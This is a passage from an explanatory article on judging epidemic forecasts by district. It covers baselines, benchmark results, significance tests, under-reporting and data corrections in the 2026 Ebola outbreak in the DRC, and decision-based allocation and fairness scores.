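A skill of 0.2 means that the model's error is 20% lower, and a negative skill means that the baseline was better. The win rate counts how often the model was closer:

win rate = forecasts closer than the baseline / all forecasts

Suppose the five invented districts had 980, 60, 130, 25 and 12 cases in the previous month, in the usual order from Capital to West. The last-value baseline uses these numbers as its forecast. Its MAE is 39.4 and its RMSE is 64.2.

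| Model | Skill by MAE | Skill by RMSE | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.62 | −0.44 | 40% |
| B | −0.02 | 0.22 | 40% |
| C | 0.18 | −0.05 | 80% |

Model C has smaller errors than the baseline in every district except Capital, yet its RMSE is slightly worse. Model B has a much better RMSE than the baseline but larger errors in South, East and West. The win rate gives every district the same weight, so a low win rate together with a good RMSE can indicate that a model works only in large districts.

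The choice of baseline also matters, because the stronger one varies between datasets. For seasonal diseases, forecasters often use a seasonal baseline, which repeats the count from the same week a year earlier. On US data for flu-like illness, this baseline had an RMSE of 0.82, compared with 1.08 for repeating the last value. For US deaths from respiratory disease between 2020 and 2025, repeating the last value had a much lower RMSE than the seasonal baseline, at 0.58 against 1.09. Developers can make the test more demanding by trying both baselines and reporting skill against the stronger one.

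### SpatialEpiBench

These two comparisons come from *SpatialEpiBench* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2026), which tests whether models make better forecasts when they also use data from neighbouring regions. Nine of its 11 main datasets are from the United States, one is from Canada and one is from Australia. Nearly all the regions are states or provinces. One dataset covers flu-like illness before the pandemic, and the rest cover COVID-19 or respiratory illness since 2020.

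Lyu and colleagues compared 11 spatial models with three simpler methods that forecast each region from its own past: an autoregressive model, a linear model called DLinear and the last-value baseline. Eight of the spatial models were general designs, many of them developed for road traffic, and three were designed for epidemics.

Lyu and colleagues tested the models with a rolling-origin evaluation. At each step, they trained every model on the latest 100 observations, using the first 80% to fit it and the rest to check it. Each model then made forecasts from the next eight origins, using the 12 most recent values as input, before they retrained it from scratch. The forecasts were for one to four weeks ahead with weekly data and one to 28 days ahead with daily data.

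Every method beat the last-value baseline less than half the time, and almost all had a higher RMSE. For flu-like illness, all of them did worse than the baseline at forecasting one week ahead, though some did slightly better at four weeks.

Lyu and colleagues then looked only at periods when cases were rising quickly. All but two of the methods were significantly worse than the baseline of repeating the last value, with errors up to 12% higher, even though that baseline should fail in such periods. The methods forecast far too few cases during outbreaks and slightly too many at other times.

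The underprediction may partly reflect the forecaster's dilemma again, because Lyu and colleagues identified outbreaks afterwards from the full data. The comparison with the baseline is stronger evidence, because the baseline forecast, which repeats the last value, is also too low in those periods and still had smaller errors.

Adding knowledge about epidemics helped somewhat. Lyu and colleagues tried giving the models the day or week of the year, ignoring zeros and outliers in training, and adding equations for how infections spread. The best combination for each model and dataset cut the RMSE by 9% on average, but the researchers chose these combinations with hindsight. Many models still did worse than the baseline.

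Data from neighbouring regions seemed to add little. An AI system that writes and tests its own forecasting code tried more than 250 ways of using spatial information, and its final model beat the last-value forecast on six of the 11 datasets. When Lyu and colleagues removed the parts that used neighbours, the model kept much of its improvement. Switching from states to 295 smaller hospital regions didn't help either. The best spatial model there had an RMSE of 0.845 for COVID-19 cases a week ahead, while the last-value forecast and DLinear both had 0.808.

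The setup may have put the larger models at a disadvantage. With daily data, 100 observations cover just over three months, so no model could learn a yearly pattern. Doubling the history improved the best model's score on two of five datasets, left it unchanged on two and worsened it on one. At least three datasets consist of seven-day averages. Consecutive averages share six days of data, so repeating the last value is a very hard forecast to beat one day ahead.

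The results may not apply to dengue or cholera, which spread differently and were not in the test. The benchmark also scores only point forecasts, so it doesn't measure whether a model's ranges are useful. It uses finalised data, not the counts available on each forecast date. In another test, on hospital admissions for RSV, a respiratory virus, one spatial model had an RMSE 24% lower than that of a forecast repeating the last value, but a model that used no data from neighbouring areas did even better.

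### IDOBE

In *IDOBE*, Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026) got results more favourable to neural networks. They divided more than a century of records into 10,799 outbreaks of 13 diseases, including measles, polio, smallpox and COVID-19, and tested 11 models on forecasts one to four weeks ahead. The table shows the average percentage error for four of the models.

| Model | Type | MAPE, 1 week ahead | MAPE, 4 weeks ahead |
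|---|---|---|---|
| ETS | Weighted average of past counts | 56% | 100% |
| ARIMA | Autoregressive | 67% | 166% |
| MLP | Simple neural network | 65% | 68% |
| TFT | Transformer neural network | 50% | 73% |

The neural networks had a clear advantage at four weeks. ETS, an old statistical method, did best before the peak, when a warning is most useful.

Several things could explain the difference from SpatialEpiBench. Adiga and colleagues trained the neural networks on thousands of outbreaks but fitted ETS and ARIMA only to the current outbreak, sometimes with as few as eight weeks of data. They also assigned outbreaks to the training and test sets at random, not by date, so a test outbreak of flu in one state could have happened in the same weeks as a training outbreak in a neighboring state. They extended each outbreak by four weeks at both ends, so consecutive outbreaks in the same place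 can share about eight weeks of data, even if one is in the training set and the other is in the test set.

IDOBE has no last-value baseline, so its results don't show whether any of the 11 models would beat one. At four weeks, ARIMA's MAPE was well above the 100% that a forecast of zero would score. Training the models on outbreaks before a certain year and testing them on later ones, alongside a last-value baseline, would show how much of the neural networks' lead remains.

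### Could the difference be luck?

The Diebold–Mariano test, which two economists published in 1995, checks whether one model's lead over another is larger than chance would explain. For each period *t*, the evaluator subtracts one model's error measure from the other's. With squared errors, the difference is:

*d*<sub>t</sub> = (error of model 1)² − (error of model 2)²

The test statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error, which is the typical amount by which the average would vary by luck:

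DM = average of *d*<sub>t</sub> / standard error of that average

If DM is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level.

The standard error has to allow for differences that are related over time. Two forecasts for four weeks ahead, made a week apart, have three weeks in common, so one surprise can spoil both. For a horizon of *h* periods and a test of *T* periods, the usual formula is:

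(standard error)² = [*γ*<sub>0</sub> + 2(*γ*<sub>1</sub> + … + *γ*<sub>h−1</sub>)] / *T*

Here *γ*<sub>0</sub> is the variance of the differences, and *γ*<sub>k</sub> is the covariance between differences *k* periods apart. With a short test and a long horizon, these covariances are hard to estimate, so the result may be unreliable.

Districts are related too, so counting each one as separate evidence makes the result look much more certain than it is. The reasoning is the same as for errors in a national total. If the differences in any two of *n* districts have a correlation of *r*, the districts together are worth only this many independent ones:

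effective number of districts = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) *r*)

With 100 districts, the effective number of independent districts is about 9 when the correlation between them, *r*, is 0.1, and about 2 when *r* is 0.5. Suppose one model's squared error is lower by 5 on average over 100 districts and 16 months, and the differences have a standard deviation of 100. Treating all 1,600 rows as independent gives a DM statistic of 2.0, which is just significant. If *r* is 0.5, the statistic is 0.28, which is far from significant.

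A simple solution is to average the differences over all districts in each period and run the test on those averages. Another is to resample the data in groups. Lyu and colleagues calculated their margins of error by repeatedly drawing whole months at random, which kept all the regions in a month together. Yang and colleagues drew rain gauges both singly and in groups of nearby gauges. Grouping raised their upper limit for the effect of leakage from 5.2% to 5.7%.

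Months within one epidemic are also related, so a two-year test that includes only one large epidemic is weak evidence of how well a model will forecast the next one, even if the test covers hundreds of districts.

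## Errors in the reported case counts

Even a well-designed test compares forecasts with reported cases, not with the number of people who fell ill. If health workers find and report a share *p* of a district's cases, then:

reported cases = *p* × real cases

In the invented country, West reported 10 cases of dengue, below its outbreak threshold of 20. If West reports only a third of its cases, 30 people were actually ill.

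| Forecast for West | Error against reported cases | Error against real cases | Scored as | Really a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −20 | Correct silence | Missed outbreak |
| 30 | +20 | 0 | False alarm | Hit |

If 30 people fall ill but only 10 cases are reported, a forecast of 10 gets a perfect score although it missed two thirds of the patients, while the correct forecast of 30 looks like a false alarm.

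This assumes that the threshold refers to real cases. If the health department based it on West's own past reports, and West has always reported a third of its cases, 20 reported cases correspond to 60 real ones and there was no outbreak. A constant *p* therefore does little harm to alerts based on a district's own history, but a change in *p* does harm them. If a new laboratory allowed West to report two thirds of its cases, the reported count would double even if the number of real cases stayed the same, and a sensible forecast would look far too low.

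Even when *p* is constant within each district, differences in *p* between districts distort comparisons. For the same percentage error, a district that reports a third of its cases adds a third as much to the MAE as it would with complete reporting, and a ninth as much to the MSE. Districts with poor surveillance therefore have less influence on a pooled metric. A ministry that distributed test kits in proportion to a perfect forecast of reported cases would also give those districts too few.

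Some models estimate *p* for each area. *A Bayesian Spatiotemporal Model to Estimate Disease Burden Using Hospital-Based Active Surveillance* (2026) does this for leptospirosis, a bacterial infection, in seven health regions. It uses travel time to hospital and active searches for cases in a few hospitals. In simulations with four such hospitals, its estimates were about 10% too low, or 5% too low when the researchers already had good information about detection.

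### Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo

On May 15, 2026, the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) declared an outbreak of Ebola caused by the Bundibugyo virus, a rare species with no approved vaccine. The outbreak spread from three health zones in mid-May to 57 by August 21, when Ituri province had 84% of the cases (Kabasele, Meyer and colleagues, *Characteristics and Monitoring of the 2026 Outbreak of Ebola Disease*, 2026). By December 2, there were 12,550 confirmed cases in 69 health zones (World Health Organization (WHO), *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, 2026).

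The real number of cases is probably much higher than the official count. On August 20, officials of Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, said that health workers were detecting only 30–40% of cases. Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak may be 3 times larger than official count* (2026) reports that modelling by the DRC's National Institute of Biomedical Research, Imperial College London and others put the true total at 10,000 to 15,000, when 5,105 cases had been confirmed. That would mean 34–51% of cases had been confirmed, which only partly agrees with Africa CDC's estimate. In Health Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak may be three times the official size*, an Africa CDC official explained that one reason for the missed cases is that Bundibugyo often causes milder symptoms without bleeding, which makes it harder to tell from other illnesses.

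Estimates from other months vary widely. ECDC's *Overview of available modelling evidence to inform the scale and potential spread* (2026), a review by the European Union's disease agency, cites one model that put infections at 3.0 to 10.2 times the confirmed cases on June 13, so 10% to 33% had been confirmed. For mid-May, it cites an estimate of only 1.2 to 2.4 times the reported count. Detection may not have worsened as much as these ratios suggest, because the May ratio was probably relative to suspected cases, not confirmed ones. The official figure in mid-May was 336 suspected cases, according to Imperial College London's *Imperial researchers estimate scale of Ebola outbreak in DRC* (2026).

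Some researchers estimate the size of an outbreak from the number of patients found abroad. If one patient in a hundred crosses the border, ten cases in Uganda imply about a thousand in the DRC. If the true figure is one in two hundred, the same ten cases imply about two thousand. Kim, Mills and Donnelly (2026) examined this sensitivity in *Cross-border travel patterns affect magnitude estimates for the Ebola Bundibugyo epidemic*.

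These estimates are national, but detection probably varies by area. An August 2026 preprint based on the government's situation reports found that 58.7% of confirmed patients in North Kivu had died by July 14, compared with 35.9% in Ituri. If the disease was equally deadly in both provinces and health workers counted every death, North Kivu's 111 deaths would imply about 309 cases, not the 189 it had confirmed. Its detection rate would then be about 61% of Ituri's. Later treatment in North Kivu could also have raised its death rate, so the difference in detection may be smaller.

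### Batches, corrections and false zeros

Global.health's *Ebola BVD* (2026), a briefing from a group that compiles public outbreak data, lists several problems in the DRC's daily reports. In report 59, confirmed cases in Ituri's health zones added up to 1,706, but the provincial total was 1,772. In report 69, the national count jumped, mainly because officials had merged provincial databases, and the counts for some zones fell. The government published no reports for July 28 and 29. In August it stopped publishing the table of cases by health zone, so anyone relying on these reports can no longer check forecasts for individual zones.

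Late reporting can make a perfect forecast look poor. Suppose a zone has ten new cases a day but publishes nothing for two days, then reports all 30 cases on the third. If the missing days are recorded as zeros, the daily counts are 0, 0 and 30. A forecast of ten cases a day then has errors of +10, +10 and −20, and a mean absolute error (MAE) of 13.3. Scoring weekly totals removes the error if all three days fall in the same week.

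Forecasters often calculate new cases by subtracting one cumulative total from the next, which gives a negative count when a correction from merging databases lowers the total. If a zone's total goes from 50 to 44 after a correction and then to 52, subtraction gives −6 new cases and then 8. *Renewed Confirmed-Case Reporting in Health Zones* (2026) treats the fall as a correction and compares 52 with the earlier 50, which gives two new cases.

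The same study shows that a run of zeros may not mean transmission has stopped. By August 2, 17 of the 51 affected health zones had gone 21 days without a new case. Ten of them later reported cases again, half of them within two weeks. The virus may have been spreading undetected, or travellers may have brought it back. Late laboratory results could also produce this pattern. If a model had forecast cases in one of these zones during the quiet period, each week of zeros would have counted as a false alarm, perhaps wrongly.

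The longest run of false zeros came before anyone knew about the outbreak. WHO's Africa director said that genetic sequencing dated its start to February, three months before the declaration, and that doctors had mistaken some early cases for malaria and typhoid (Semafor, *Ebola spread undetected for months, WHO says*, 2026). A model that warned of Ebola in Ituri in April would have been right, but scoring it against the official counts would have recorded a false alarm.

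### What counts as a case

The count also depends on whether it includes suspected cases. On May 27, Global.health's records included 906 suspected cases in the DRC, and on June 2, there were 363 confirmed cases. A forecaster who joined the two series would see a 60% fall in cases even though the epidemic was growing.

The difference was even larger for deaths, with the DRC reporting 10 confirmed and 223 suspected as of May 24. In a US CDC study, *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus*, Mooring, Koval and colleagues (2026) therefore ran their model three times, assuming 50, 100 or 200 deaths by that date. The model simulates how each patient infects others. With 70% of patients in isolation, the share of simulations that reached 10,000 cases by August 22 was 6% when they assumed 50 deaths and 42% when they assumed 200.

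### Data vintages

A data vintage is the set of figures as they stood on a particular date. The count for the first week of July may be higher in the August 8 vintage than in the July 8 vintage because late reports have since arrived.

The choice of vintage can change which model looks best. Suppose North has 100 cases in week 1, 130 in week 2 and 169 in week 3, but only 60% of the week 2 cases have reached the health department by the end of that week. A simple growth model assumes that cases will change by the same percentage as in the previous week.

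| Data used | Week 1 | Week 2 | Growth model's forecast for week 3 | Error | Last-value forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final figures | 100 | 130 | 169 | 0 | 130 | −39 |
| Figures at the end of week 2 | 100 | 78 | 61 | −108 | 78 | −91 |

The growth model makes no errors in the retrospective test and easily beats the last-value baseline, but in real use it does worse than the baseline because missing reports make a rise in cases look like a fall.

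Forecasters can reduce the problem by nowcasting, which means estimating the complete count from an incomplete one. If about 60% of cases are usually reported by the end of the week, the estimate for a week with 78 reported cases is 78/0.6 = 130. But the share changes when laboratories have a backlog. If the share was 50%, the full count would be 156, and if it was 70%, about 111. *Planetary Prediction Engine* (2026) nowcast the Ebola case series in this way before using it to predict which health zones the virus would reach next.

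Models don't always rank differently in real time than in retrospective tests. *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (2026) compared six methods of estimating how fast flu spreads, using 18 weekly vintages of simulated data. The two methods that were most accurate in the retrospective test also had the smallest errors in real time. Real corrections can be less regular than simulated ones, as the Ebola reports show.

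In a simulated epidemic, researchers know the true number of infections. *Reservoir* (2026), a large set of simulated epidemics, distorts the true numbers with under-reporting, weekend dips, batched laboratory results and delays. A developer could use such data to score a model against both the reported and the true counts.

Evaluators also have to choose which version of the case counts to treat as final. They can fix this in advance, for example by using the figures as they stand eight weeks after each forecast period ends. Waiting longer gives more complete counts, but during the Ebola outbreak there was no obvious point to stop waiting. ECDC's *Ebola disease outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda* (2026) describes the DRC's figures as "under continuous review and harmonisation".

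### Six-month scenarios and what followed

The preprint that compared death rates also projected total confirmed cases under three main scenarios for six months from July 14, when there were 2,073. The last row of the table shows the nearest available counts.

| Scenario | After 1 month (August 14) | After 3 months (October 14) | After 6 months (January 14, 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid containment | 2,535 | 2,623 | 2,624 |
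| Continued slowdown | 3,031 | 3,787 | 3,942 |
| Constant 47.6 new cases a day | 3,502 | 6,361 | 10,839 |
| Confirmed cases | 4,566 (August 13) | 6,250 (September 1) | 12,550 (December 2) |

After one month, the outbreak was 30% above the highest scenario, according to WHO's August 13 count (2026). By September 1, cases had nearly reached that scenario's October figure, according to Xinhua's *Africa CDC says too early to declare DR Congo Ebola outbreak under control* (2026). By November 12, the affected countries had 11,145 cases in total, nearly all of them in the DRC, according to Xinhua's *Ebola cases top 11,000 at 6-month mark, challenges remain* (2026). The highest scenario therefore placed its six-month figure about two months too late.

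The merged databases account for some of the increase, but the epidemic also sped up. Global.health counted 546 new cases in the first full week of August, or 78 a day.

Two further scenarios changed the growth rate and final size of the "continued slowdown" curve by 30%. The pessimistic one gave 4,567 cases after one month, one more than WHO's count for August 13. The match was luck, because the same curve gives about 3,500 cases on July 14, far more than the 2,073 confirmed by then, and its six-month total was only 5,139. The optimistic scenario gave 1,525 cases after one month, fewer than the country had already confirmed.

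The scenarios are projections, not forecasts, and the preprint did not predict rapid containment, so these misses do not by themselves show that the model forecasts badly. The preprint also tested the model's forecasts by refitting the slowdown curve to data from four earlier dates and comparing the results with the count on July 14. All four results were too low. The one from about three weeks earlier was 27.0% below the count, and the one from six days earlier was 5.7% below.

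The 5.7% error is a share of all cases since May and amounts to about 118 cases. The growth rate in those six days implies about 280 new cases, so the model missed roughly two fifths of them. Errors look smaller when measured against cumulative totals because most of the cases have already happened when the forecast is made.

The US CDC's scenarios are harder to check. Assuming 50 deaths by May 24, Mooring and colleagues found that 65% of simulations reached 20,000 cases by August 22 if only 20% of patients were isolated. With 70% isolated, 94% stayed below 10,000. The simulations include undetected cases, so the 5,458 cases confirmed as of August 21 may fit the second scenario only because many others were missed. If health workers were detecting 30–40% of cases, the real total was about 13,600 to 18,200, which few of the simulations with 70% isolation reached.

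To test the model properly, an evaluator would need to rerun it with the actual share of patients who were isolated. Kabasele and colleagues had no current figure even for the share isolated within 24 hours. ECDC also warned that the model assumed a high rate of transmission and might overestimate infections.

### Dropping zeros and outliers

If some of the counts are wrong, an evaluator can leave out zeros and extreme values before scoring. Lyu and colleagues did this as an additional check on their spatial models, and the errors of many methods fell by 10–25%. A common rule treats a count as an outlier if it is above this limit:

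upper limit = *Q*<sub>3</sub> + 1.5 × (*Q*<sub>3</sub> − *Q*<sub>1</sub>)

A quarter of the counts are below *Q*<sub>1</sub> and a quarter are above *Q*<sub>3</sub>. In the season shown earlier, North had 20, 60, 200, 120, 40 and 10 cases from May to October. Suppose it also had 5, 0, 5 and 10 from January to April, and 5 and 0 in November and December. Without the zeros, *Q*<sub>1</sub> is 5 and *Q*<sub>3</sub> is 60, so the limit is 142.5. The rule removes July, the only month in which North passed its outbreak threshold of 150. The last-value baseline's MAE for the season then falls from 63.3 to 48, and if a model forecast no cases in July, that error would not count in its score.

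Most of the monthly counts in the Mexican dengue study were zero, and many of those municipalities probably had no dengue. Dropping these true zeros makes a model that predicts a few cases everywhere look better than it is, because its false alarms are not scored. Like scoring only outbreak months, this selects rows by their outcome and can reward bad forecasts.

Evaluators should exclude dates when a documented correction changed the case counts, such as the day Congolese officials merged their databases. No epidemic model could have predicted that date, so a large error on it doesn't measure how well the model predicts the spread of Ebola. The reason for excluding a date should be the documented correction, not the size of the number, and the same exclusions should apply to every model. Evaluators also need to know whether a health zone reported no cases or sent no report. The table should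 show a zero where a zone looked for cases and found none, and a blank where the report is missing.

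## Judging forecasts by the decisions they inform

The health department in the invented country still has to choose one of its three models. Model A had the most accurate total, Model B the lowest MSE, and Model C the lowest MAE and the best alerts. Which of these matters most depends on what the department will do with the forecasts.

| Decision | What the forecast has to get right | Suitable measure |
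|---|---|---|
| Buying supplies for the whole country | The national total | Error of the total |
| Preparing hospital beds | The upper end of the range in each district | Quantile score, by district |
| Choosing districts for spraying or vaccination | The order of the districts | Precision among the top-ranked districts |
| Early warning | Whether a district will pass its outbreak threshold | Recall at a tolerable false-alarm rate |
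| Dividing a fixed supply | Each district's share of the need | Allocation score |

The department also has to decide how to rank districts for spraying. If it has two crews and sends them where cases are highest relative to the outbreak threshold, they should go to North and East. Model C ranks those two districts first, while Model B ranks Capital and North first and Model A ranks Capital and South first.

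### Hospital beds and early warnings

Suppose that preparing a bed costs *C* and leaving a patient without one does harm worth *L*. An extra bed is worth preparing as long as the chance that a patient will need it is above *C*/*L*. The best number of beds is therefore the forecast's quantile at this level:

1 − *C*/*L*

North had five equally likely outcomes: 20, 40, 60, 100 and 280 cases. If every case needs a bed and *L* is twice *C*, the hospital should prepare 60 beds. It should prepare 100 if *L* is four times *C*, and 280 if *L* is ten times *C*.

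The quantile score, also called pinball loss, measures how good such a forecast was. For a quantile *q* at level *τ* and a count *y*:

quantile score = *τ* × (*y* − *q*) if *y* is above *q*, otherwise (1 − *τ*) × (*q* − *y*)

At the 90% level, being one bed short counts nine times as much as having one bed too many. The WIS averages such scores over several levels, so it combines the needs of hospitals that weigh shortages against spare beds very differently. Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, point out that the usual WIS weights come from a mathematical approximation and are not based on any public health decision.

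The same reasoning applies to alerts. If a response costs a sixth of the harm it would prevent, the department should respond whenever the probability of an outbreak is above about 17%. It would therefore send crews to North, where the probability is 20%, and accept that most such alerts will be false. An evaluator can compare models for this purpose by setting each model's alert threshold to give the same false-alarm rate and then comparing their recall.

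### Dividing a fixed supply

Often the department can't buy more supplies and only has to decide where to send them. Gerding and colleagues developed the allocation score for this situation. The evaluator works out how someone who trusted the forecast would divide the supply, waits for the real counts, and adds up the unmet need in every district. The evaluator then subtracts the shortage that nobody could have avoided:

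allocation score = sum of unmet need in all districts − (total need − total supply, if positive)

A score of zero means that even perfect knowledge of the future would not have helped more people.

With a probabilistic forecast, the best division sends each treatment to the district most likely to need it. Suppose the department has 160 treatments for North and for another district that is certain to have 100 cases. Both have an expected count of 100, but sending 80 treatments to each would leave an average of 64 people untreated. Sending 100 to the other district and 60 to North would reduce that average to 52, because North has only a 40% chance of needing more than 60. When the forecasts are smooth distributions, the best division gives every district the same chance of running out.

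Models A, B and C give only point forecasts, so the simplest rule is to divide the supply in proportion to them. This is the best division if every district's forecast has the same relative uncertainty. The table shows the allocation scores for three sizes of supply, with the last-value baseline for comparison.

| Forecast | 1,000 treatments | 1,400 treatments | 2,000 treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
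| Model A | 0 | 160 | 126 |
| Model B | 0 | 155 | 50 |
| Model C | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Last-value baseline | 0 | 141 | 101 |

With 1,400 treatments, the department could have treated everyone. Allocating them by Model A's forecasts leaves 140 people in North and 20 in East untreated, while Capital has 150 treatments left over. Using Model C's forecasts leaves about 50 people untreated, all in Capital. Models A and B both do worse than dividing the treatments according to last month's cases, even though A predicted the total exactly and B had the lowest MSE.

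With only 1,000 treatments, all the scores are zero because no district receives more than it can use. Every treatment reaches a patient whichever forecast the department follows. Forecasts matter most for this decision when the supply is close to the total need.

Doubling all of a model's forecasts would not change its allocation score, because the shares would stay the same. The score therefore does not help in deciding how much to buy.

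### The test on COVID-19 hospital forecasts

Gerding and colleagues applied the score to forecasts of US hospital admissions during the Omicron wave of winter 2021–22. They imagined dividing 15,000 units of a medical resource among the 50 states and Washington, DC, two weeks ahead, with each new admission needing one unit. They also divided the units in proportion to population, without a forecast. The table gives averages over 13 weeks.

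| Method | WIS | Rank by WIS | Allocation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDhub-ensemble | 70 | 2 | 389 |
| Division by population | – | – | 464 |
| COVIDhub-trained_ensemble | 87 | 4 | 483 |
| CU-select | 81 | 3 | 502 |
| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns | 67 | 1 | 526 |
| COVIDhub-baseline | 93 | 5 | 594 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 112 | 7 | 643 |
| MUNI-ARIMA | 116 | 8 | 707 |
| JHUAPL-Gecko | 110 | 6 | 929 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 155 | 9 | 1,473 |

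Only one of the nine forecasts led to a better division than population figures did, and any health department already has those figures. The WIS could not have shown this, because it applies only to forecasts and a division based on population is not a forecast.

WIS and the allocation score ranked the models in a similar order overall (the Spearman coefficient is 0.83), but their rankings differed more in single weeks. For January 3, 2022, near the peak, JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best WIS and the third-worst allocation score. Allocating by its forecasts would have sent too many units to states such as Pennsylvania and Michigan and too few to Florida and California. CU-select's forecasts were generally too low, but it had the best allocation score that week because it better predicted how the states would compare with each other.

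The evaluation covered one wave of one disease. The teams did not know their forecasts would be scored this way, and Gerding and colleagues had to estimate full distributions from the 23 quantiles each team submitted. They suggest that a forecasting project could avoid these last two problems by announcing the score in advance and asking teams to submit their proposed allocations.

### Objections to scoring by decisions

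The ranking depends on an assumed supply. In the week of January 3, the order of the models changed little for supplies near the actual need. But when Gerding and colleagues averaged the score over supplies from 200 to 60,000 units, USC-SI_kJalpha fell from fourth to eighth of the 11 methods. A department that is unsure of its supply can average the score over the amounts it thinks likely. Ordinary scores such as MSE and WIS have a similar problem, since using them implies a view about which errors matter most.

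The basic version also counts an untreated patient as the same loss everywhere and leaves out transport and storage costs. An evaluator can vary the loss by place and include those costs, although a department may struggle to put numbers on either.

A more serious objection is that officials don't divide supplies by formula. They also rely on local knowledge and face political pressure. Gerding and colleagues reply that the formula is only a device for comparing forecasts, but accept that it doesn't show whether a forecast adds anything to what officials already know. They propose pilot studies and simulation exercises. Officials could, for example, record their planned allocation before and after seeing a forecast, and an evaluator could score both.

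The score is also unsuitable for resources that prevent cases, such as vaccines. If crews spray North because Model C forecast 205 cases, and only 90 occur, the forecast may still have been right about how many cases would have occurred without spraying. Gerding and colleagues limit their method to resources for treating people who are already ill, such as beds and ventilators.

### Who goes without

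The allocation score counts every untreated patient equally, so it can't show whether the shortage is concentrated in a few districts. With 1,000 treatments, all three models scored zero, but the share of patients treated in each district would have been very different.

| District | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 82% | 83% | 68% |
| North | 21% | 50% | 82% |
| South | 76% | 44% | 77% |
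| East | 36% | 10% | 84% |
| West | 71% | 42% | 80% |

In *Auditing the fairness of the US COVID-19 forecast hub's case prediction models*, Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues (2025) at the University of Maryland looked for real differences of this kind in weekly forecasts from 36 teams for 3,067 counties between July 2020 and October 2022. They calculated the average quantile score per resident and used regression to relate its square root to each county's racial makeup or level of urbanisation. The regressions adjusted for the state, the share of older residents, common health conditions, the type of model and the phase of the pandemic.

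The square root of the forecast error was 6.5% higher in rural counties and small towns than in large metropolitan areas, and 2.7% higher in small and medium-sized cities. The rural gap in the error itself was therefore roughly 13%. This gap was widest for forecasts one week ahead and had nearly disappeared by four weeks.

Errors were also higher in counties with more Hispanic residents. Abrar and colleagues describe this as a 21.6% increase for every 1% increase in the Hispanic population. That can't be right, because a county with ten percentage points more Hispanic residents would then have about seven times the error. The figure makes sense if it compares an entirely Hispanic county with an entirely White one. A ten-point difference would then raise the square root of the error by about 2% and the error itself by about 4%. On the same scale, errors were 2.4% lower for Black populations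 and 48.5% lower for Asian populations. The Asian figure is a long extrapolation, since the median county is 0.7% Asian. The audit left out American Indian and Alaska Native populations because most counties had too few of these residents.

The differences changed over time. In the first phase of the pandemic, the square-root error was about twice as high for Black and Hispanic populations as for White ones. In a later phase, it was 42.5% lower for Black populations and 8.2% lower for Hispanic ones.

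Part of the rural gap probably reflects the random variation in small counts described earlier. The simple baseline models in the audit had a rural gap of 4.9%, close to the 5.3% for ensembles, so most of the ensembles' gap probably has little to do with their design. For Hispanic populations, the baselines had a larger gap than the ensembles, 28.1% compared with 18.3%. The regressions did not adjust for how many cases each county had, so a county with a higher infection rate will tend to have a larger error per resident even if its percentage error is the same.

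In an earlier audit that included income, *A fairness assessment of mobility-based COVID-19 case prediction models*, Erfani and Frias-Martinez (2023) trained two kinds of model on case counts and smartphone location data for 3,036 counties in 2020. For forecasts one day ahead, percentage errors were lower in richer counties (a rank correlation of −0.13 for both models) and higher in more rural ones (0.21 and 0.20). These correlations are weak, and because percentage errors tend to be large where counts are small, some of the rural effect would appear with almost any model.

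Erfani and Frias-Martinez suspected that the location data were partly responsible, because the data contain less information about older, poorer and rural people. But they did not test the same models without the data. In the later audit, the rural gap was 5.8% for models that used location data and 8.8% for models that did not. Those models may have differed in other ways too, but the result does not support the idea that dropping location data would make forecasts fairer.

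Attempts to fix unequal errors have had mixed results. *Assessing the Impact of Case Correction Methods* (2024) tested two ways of correcting case counts for under-reporting before training a model. One narrowed the difference in error between majority-White and majority-minority counties, and the other widened it. *Fairness Correction in COVID-19 Predictive Models Using Demographic Optimization* (Awasthi, Abrar and colleagues, 2026) changed the training instead. Its method checks whether a neural network's errors are related to counties' racial makeup and, if so, increases the penalty for errors. This reduced the differences between groups more than three existing methods did. Errors can become more equal because a model gets less accurate for the groups it used to predict well, so a health department should ask for each group's error before and after such a change.

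### Forecasts that add up

Reconciliation adjusts separate national and district forecasts so that the districts add up to the national figure. For percentages, such as the share of doctor visits due to flu-like illness, the national figure must instead equal a population-weighted average of the district figures. *Improving probabilistic infectious disease forecasting through coherence* describes this requirement for ten US regions.

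Suppose the ministry has a separate national forecast of 1,400 cases, which is exactly right, while Model C's district forecasts add up to 1,252. The gap is 148 cases. If the forecasts' errors are unrelated, a standard method changes each district's forecast by:

gap × (error variance of that district's forecast) / (sum of the error variances of all the forecasts, including the national one)

If the ministry reconciles the district forecasts with a perfect national forecast and treats all six forecasts as equally reliable, each district's forecast rises by about 25 cases. This makes the district forecasts worse. The forecast for West rises from 10 to 35, which causes a false alarm, and the MAE rises from 32.4 to 45.2.

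Now suppose past errors were typically 150 cases in Capital, 5 in each of the other districts and 10 for the national forecast. Reconciliation then assigns nearly the whole gap to Capital, which raises its forecast to 997 and lowers the MAE to about 3. Reconciliation can help a great deal if the ministry knows which district forecasts are unreliable, and to know that it needs past errors by district.

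*Probabilistic Reconciliation of Count Time Series* (2022) reports that reconciled forecasts are generally more accurate than the originals, but forecasts for some districts can get worse even when the average improves. *Coherent Hierarchical Forecasting for Proportion and Discrete Time Series* (2026) tested forecasts of weekly US counts by state, region and nation over 26 weeks, and found that simply combining the lower-level forecasts into distributions for the totals gave worse results than an established reconciliation method.

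*Forecasting national and regional level intensive care unit bed demand during COVID-19* used the top-down method for Italy because regional data were noisy, but it split the national forecast by each region's forecast share instead of fixed proportions. A region whose share is too low will still be short of beds. Using a larger area's forecast locally can also make the uncertainty look too small. In the US flu study described earlier, *Local Influenza Forecasts Outperform State-Level Forecasts in the United States*, the 95% intervals of state forecasts contained 59% of local outcomes one week ahead, compared with 91% for local forecasts. That study left out areas with fewer than 250,000 people, so it doesn't show whether local forecasts would work as well in rural areas.

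### What reporting guidelines require
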